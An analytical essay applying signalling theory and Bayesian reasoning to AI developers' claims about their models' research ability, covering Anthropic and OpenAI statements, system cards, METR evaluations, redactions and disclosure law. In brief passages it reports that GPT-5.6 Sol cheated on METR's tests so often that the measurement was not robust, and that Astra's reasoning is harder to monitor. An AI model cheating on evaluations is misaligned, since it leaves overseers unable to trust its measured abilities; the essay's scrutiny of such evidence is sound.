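In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when a speaker can make claims without penalty and the listener can't verify them, the claims convey less information as the two parties' interests diverge.

Suppose a model's research ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer knows the true value, and the investor wants to estimate it accurately. The developer would like the investor's estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount $b$. An exact figure isn't credible, because the developer would always add a bit. A vague statement can be, and with two possible statements, "weak" and "strong", the dividing line falls at

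$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

If $b$ is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, so "strong" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. An investor who hears "weak" guesses 0.15, and one who hears "strong" guesses 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and investors learn nothing from what the developer says.

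If the developer wants a regulator's estimate to be 0.1 too low, the line between "weak" and "strong" moves to 0.7 by the same reasoning. The developer then calls a model at 0.5 "strong" to investors and "weak" to regulators, and neither statement misleads a listener who knows how the developer talks. A reader who sees both statements can work out that the model's ability is between 0.3 and 0.7, which neither audience could learn from its own statement. Comparing what a company tells different audiences is therefore useful, though a developer that expects the comparison may choose its words differently.

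### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed claims that listeners can verify. Suppose a developer's test score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer can publish it or stay silent but can't fake it. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that a silent developer has about 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the lowest scorer has nothing to gain by publishing, and nearly everyone has published.

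This result depends on several conditions that don't hold for AI developers. Outsiders can't verify most claims about a company's internal research. They often don't know that a test or an incident exists, so they don't notice when a document leaves it out. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets, which is one reason Anthropic might withhold even flattering evidence of faster research.

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Investors welcome high research ability in a model but regulators worry about it, so a developer that says nothing about it could be hiding either strength or weakness.

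### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Over the past year, Anthropic has told several audiences how much of its work Claude does. *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (Tech Newsday) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaking to the head of the software company Salesforce. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) covers Anthropic's securities filing.

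| Date and audience | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, head of Salesforce | Claude writing 90% of the code is "absolutely true now" | Work at Anthropic and at some companies it works with |
| June 2026, the public | Claude wrote over 80% of the code | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May |
| September 2026, readers of the system card | Claude isn't close to replacing researchers | Whole jobs, especially senior ones |
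| October 2026, investors | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | September |
| November 2026, investors | Claude will discover compute multipliers by itself | The future, with no date |

Claude's share of the code seems to fall from 90% to 80% and then rise again. But the 80% covers only merged code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's leadership puts the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code count too. Suppose 40% of new code gets merged, and Claude writes 80% of that and 97% of the rest. Its total share is

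$$0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.97 \approx 0.90.$$

Both figures can be true on the same day, so the rise between June and October doesn't prove that Claude took over more of the work.

According to the June essay, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. A more than fivefold rise in one quarter would be very surprising, so the two documents probably count different things.

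A reader can check the filing's two figures against each other. People wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code in 2024. If Claude now wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe of people who mostly direct and review. For engineers to write no more than they used to, Claude's share would have to be at least

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{45} \approx 98\%.$$

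The filing may well be accurate, since "over 90%" is consistent with 98%. But its figures mainly show that Anthropic produces far more code than before, and the June essay concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

None of this contradicts the system card. A researcher who leaves all the typing to Claude can still be hard to replace if they choose the experiments and judge the results. Anthropic makes much the same point publicly in the essay, writing that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

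The essay is less clear about the word "open-ended". It describes an April 2026 project as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. The agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of a gap that they closed:

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the performance they achieved, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own performance, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

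Kirgis and colleagues list the same project among verifiable tasks. Their label fits better, because the agents always knew what would count as success. Similarly, the essay reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding problems, as judged by another Claude. In its example, Claude found an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer had given it very little guidance, but the answer could be checked by whether the crashes stopped.

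A reader who doesn't know these details could easily conclude from the essay that Claude was further along in research than the system cards suggest. Anthropic may not have chosen the word for this effect, since many researchers use it loosely.

Brown's roadshow prediction is also compatible with the card, because he was talking about a future model and the card describes a current one. But he gave no date, so no result in the next few years could prove him wrong.

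### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of Astra that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. The same day, OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement in its system card.

Pachocki's claim fits that rating, since an intern is less useful than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High. Brockman's claim is harder to reconcile with it, because AGI usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, and such a system could presumably assist a researcher as well as an engineer could. But AGI has no agreed test, so nobody can show that he was wrong. Under Crawford and Sobel's theory, listeners should discount claims of this sort.

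The safety overview lists seven main points about the launch, and none concerns self-improvement. One point is that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI also tells customers this in the launch post, so it includes at least some unwelcome findings in its marketing.

### The training job missing from the system card

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna on 9 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a claim from the launch presentation that a researcher had given Sol a vague prompt to run Luna's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour after its initial training. Sol was told to find the right settings, pick graphics chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. OpenAI's Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously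 have done this, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

By 11 July, her colleague Jason Liu had explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them for Luna and run the job. Liu still called it "a huge deal", because it saved two researchers perhaps two weeks each.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, rates the whole family below High for self-improvement. It says Sol and the mid-sized Terra "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes" for varied models and goals. It does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

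The presentation and the card don't contradict each other, because adapting a recipe for a sibling model is much easier than designing one for an unfamiliar model. But the card should have included the job, with Liu's explanation, because saving researchers about four weeks of work is direct evidence about the kind of help that the High level measures. Including it probably wouldn't have changed the rating, since one job is weak evidence about the effect on every researcher.

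Kirgis and colleagues document the omission but not a motive for it. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid drawing regulators' attention to a model that trains other models. It may also have kept to a fixed set of tests, or considered the job too routine to report. Timing is a poor explanation, since the card includes Luna's own test scores. The written launch post, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), doesn't mention the Luna job either, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if the company had planned to promote the job to customers while keeping it from regulators.

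The post and the card present the same tests differently. The post combines them into an index of recursive self-improvement, on which Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%, and says that Sol is "accelerating internal research across the board". On the test of speeding up a small model's training, Sol scored 9.69%, less than the cheaper Terra's 14.5%. The card gives the best human score, 72.38%, but the post's table leaves it out. Customers see how much Sol improved on its predecessor, while readers of the card also see how far it is from the best human work, and both comparisons are accurate.

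### Whether admitting a limit goes against a developer's interest

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. A developer's admission that its model lacks research judgement can look like such a statement, because it gives customers and investors a reason to prefer a competitor and the company could have said nothing.

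But the same admission helps justify classifying the model as below a capability threshold, and it may reassure regulators and the public. It probably costs the developer few sales, because most customers want help with code and office work, not a replacement for a senior AI researcher. Admitting one fault can also make the rest of a document more believable.

It is therefore better to ask how much a particular admission could hurt the developer. A developer loses very little by admitting that its model can't replace its senior researchers. The GPT-5.6 card makes a more damaging admission, that METR, an outside evaluator, caught Sol cheating so often that METR didn't consider its measurement of the model's ability robust. This could put off customers, and it weakens the evidence that the model is below a threshold. Even so, OpenAI suggests that the cheating may partly reflect "improved instruction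 following" and greater persistence, which could appeal to customers.

A motive to deny an ability doesn't make the denial false. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a job, and a developer whose model can't do it says so 95% of the time. If a developer whose model can do the job would deny it 10% of the time, a denial raises the probability of a real limit to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.10} \approx 0.90.$$

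If that developer would deny it 40% of the time, the probability is about 0.70, so the denial is still evidence, though weaker.

Developers also have mixed incentives when they issue warnings. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* observed that the company was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning where it might lead. The Decoder mentions critics who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over an earlier model. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power but also invites regulation that could cost the company a lot. The offer to pause commits Anthropic to little for now, because it applies only if other leading developers verifiably pause as well.

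Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both are likely. People who expect AI to improve itself have a reason to join a company that is trying to build such AI, so its staff may sincerely hold beliefs that also help the company sell shares.

### The incentives of critics and evaluators

Latent Space had early access to Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens and concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer. Latent Space says it wrote about Astra rather than a competitor because OpenAI offered the most generous trial limits. The verdict may still be right, but a developer can use free access to influence which model gets attention.

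Kirgis and colleagues disclose that two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, paid for their study, and that OpenAI supplied the credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's contribution evidently didn't secure a favourable result. The core team's reputation is probably a larger stake, because its members are known to doubt runaway self-improvement and the agents' failure supports their view. News outlets have commercial incentives too. The Decoder invites readers to subscribe for news "without the hype", so its readers may expect scepticism.

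Critics also affect how much developers disclose. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's system cards lack much of what Anthropic's include. A longer card gives critics more failures to quote, which can make the more open company look worse and give every developer a reason to publish less. Outsiders know about Mythos Preview's 160 reruns of the same code only because Anthropic published them.

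## Checking a stated limit from outside the company

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it on a research problem. Comparing the result with what people would have achieved for the same money is harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading models, has proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

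METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that people need roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each further 1% of improvement. The Decoder reports that six AI models tried to improve a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The agents made only small contributions, while by that estimate $10,000 would have paid people for about four more 1% improvements. The method doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and a contest with a clear score can't test research judgement.

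Outsiders can also question a developer's evidence. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. A METR survey of 349 technical workers, listed on METR's Chinese-language research page, *研究*, found a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR doubts even this lower figure. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic's staff had a stronger model.

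### Why Claude Fable 5 was hard to test

Public access is less useful when the developer has restricted the model. Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at Princeton University, chose Opus 4.8 for their six-day projects after trial runs with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They couldn't use the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with AI development. One of the team's two questions, about changing a language model's weights, was close to the restricted area.

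The restriction could only make Fable 5 look worse, so a good paper from it would still have been informative. But a bad paper couldn't have confirmed a stated limit, because the restriction might have caused the failure.

### METR's tests of Mythos 5.1

An evaluator that works with the developer can ask for a less restricted model. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran three tests:

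- Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest.

Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models. It did much better on the speedrun than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models specifically for similar tasks. On the other two tests, which require the most judgement, it performed below expert level. METR concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that it noticeably speeds up researchers.

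This supports Anthropic's claim that the model isn't close to replacing its researchers, but it is less independent than it looks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR notes that the employee's impressions matched its own results on judgement, but this agreement adds little because Anthropic's claim also rests on staff impressions. METR also used a source it can't disclose, and it wasn't trying to verify whether the model was below Anthropic's threshold.

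METR had found similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview. According to the reference page *METR*, that model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. But the model judged its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

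### Outside tests of OpenAI and Google models

METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the model's cheating made the result unreliable. For GPT-5, OpenAI had arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. These tests cover some of the abilities used in research, but none directly measures whether a model can choose a good research question.

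There is much less outside evidence about Google. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its model evaluations, and none covers a Google model. But Google took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and decided which non-public information METR could publish. The report was mainly about whether agents inside these companies could escape control, so it is a poor substitute for a test of research ability.

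### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

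METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers that figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

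Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was a single jump after which progress continued at its old pace. He thinks this explanation fails once results from the internal models are included.

The private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report was also less reassuring than the public one, which stated that AI was not yet making research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two. It also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but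 a reader could have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic had judged in September that it hadn't been.

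Part of this disagreement may be about what to count. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without that extra help would be 1.18 times as fast. AI's own contribution is then a factor of

$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6.$$

At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives $2.8/1.36 \approx 2.1$. So someone looking at the total pace could say that progress has roughly doubled, while someone counting only AI's contribution could say it hasn't, unless the true figure is near the top of the range. The calculation also leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

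None of this contradicts the claim about replacing researchers. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and AI could double that pace while people still chose every research question.

### What the redactions hide

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

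METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. This partly solves the problem of silence, because readers at least know something is missing. They still can't weigh the evidence themselves. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's record is some reassurance that it doesn't simply approve what a company gives it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

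### The new terms of access

Both companies have announced closer arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
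| Company's power over publication | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. This kind of access is better for following up odd findings, since an evaluator may be able to look at another dataset without negotiating a new scope. OpenAI's arrangement relies less on a single organisation's judgement. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

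Delays could matter a lot for a claim about current ability. Only 75 days separated GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's first model with a High rating for self-improvement, so a finding delayed by two months could be about a model that the company had nearly replaced.

It's too early to say how narrow Anthropic's redactions will be under the new terms. The heavily redacted assessment came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the terms, but METR had started work on it two months before the announcement.

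METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR doesn't depend on developers for income. It still needs them to grant access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no sign that this softened its criticism of Anthropic, but readers would have more protection if the company couldn't choose its evaluator.

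### Two disputes at OpenAI and a federal investigation

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak openly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

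The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he argues that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they can share may tell evaluators less than the rules allow, which would weaken any assessment based on interviews.

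David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* quotes him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson knows better than almost anyone how the company writes these reports, so his complaint is a reason to look for outside confirmation of a system card's claims. But because it is about the company's culture and doesn't identify a false statement in any report, it isn't a reason to assume that a particular test score is wrong.

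The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, can legally demand documents and testimony, which evaluators cannot do. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

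A subpoena isn't a finding that a company broke the law, and the reported demands aren't specifically about research ability. The investigation could still produce internal documents relevant to a stated limit, but the public may never see them.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally, but they don't have to publish these.

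The law doesn't require a score for research ability. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, so poor research judgement matters only where it affects one of those risks. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

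SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who gives METR confidential information can't count on the same protection.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter have to give more detail. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. In the report, they must explain how they tested the model and how they tried to get its best performance, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples would be better evidence of typical behaviour than the three failures Anthropic selected for the Mythos Preview card. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the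 capabilities developers should consider, and it also generally calls for independent outside evaluation.

But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, published only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR has also written a guide for AI company staff that covers laws in New York and Illinois. For now, a reader checking a claim about research ability will learn more from voluntary disclosures than from anything these rules make public.

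### A worked check of one claim

Suppose a developer writes that its model is "not close to replacing our researchers". Bayes' rule shows how much this statement should change a reader's beliefs. The numbers here are invented.

Before reading the statement, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that it is true. If it is true, the developer would say so 95% of the time. If it is false, the developer would still say so 50% of the time. The probability after reading the statement is

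$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.50} \approx 0.82.$$

Now suppose that an outside tester makes the same statement instead. The tester would also say it 95% of the time if it were true, but only 20% of the time if it were false:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.20} \approx 0.92.$$

The starting estimate of 70% should come from evidence such as the rejected papers and Epoch AI's tests of real work, adjusted for how much newer the model is. A reader who starts at 40% reaches only 56% after the developer's statement and 76% after the tester's.

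The 95% depends on how readily the speaker would state a real limit. A developer that wanted to impress investors might state one less often. If the figure were 80%, the developer's statement would raise the probability to 79% instead of 82%.

The 50% depends on the developer's incentives, whether its staff would notice that the model had become good enough, and how loosely the word "close" can be read. If a developer would make the statement 95% of the time whether or not it was true, the reader's estimate would stay at 70%.

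The tester's 20% depends on whether its tests would detect the ability, whether it had the full model, and whether it could publish an unwelcome result. If relying on the developer's information made it repeat a false claim 40% of the time, the probability would be 85%. The tester and the developer also have to be making the same claim. METR's finding that Mythos 5.1 probably can't automate projects of several weeks is narrower than "not close", because a model could fail at such projects and still be fairly close to managing them.

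A reader who has both statements might want to combine them. If the developer and the tester made their mistakes independently, the probability would rise to about 95%. But suppose that, whenever the developer makes the claim falsely, the tester repeats it 60% of the time because it uses the developer's data and interviews the developer's staff. Then the probability is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.60} \approx 0.88,$$

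which is lower than the 92% from an independent tester alone.
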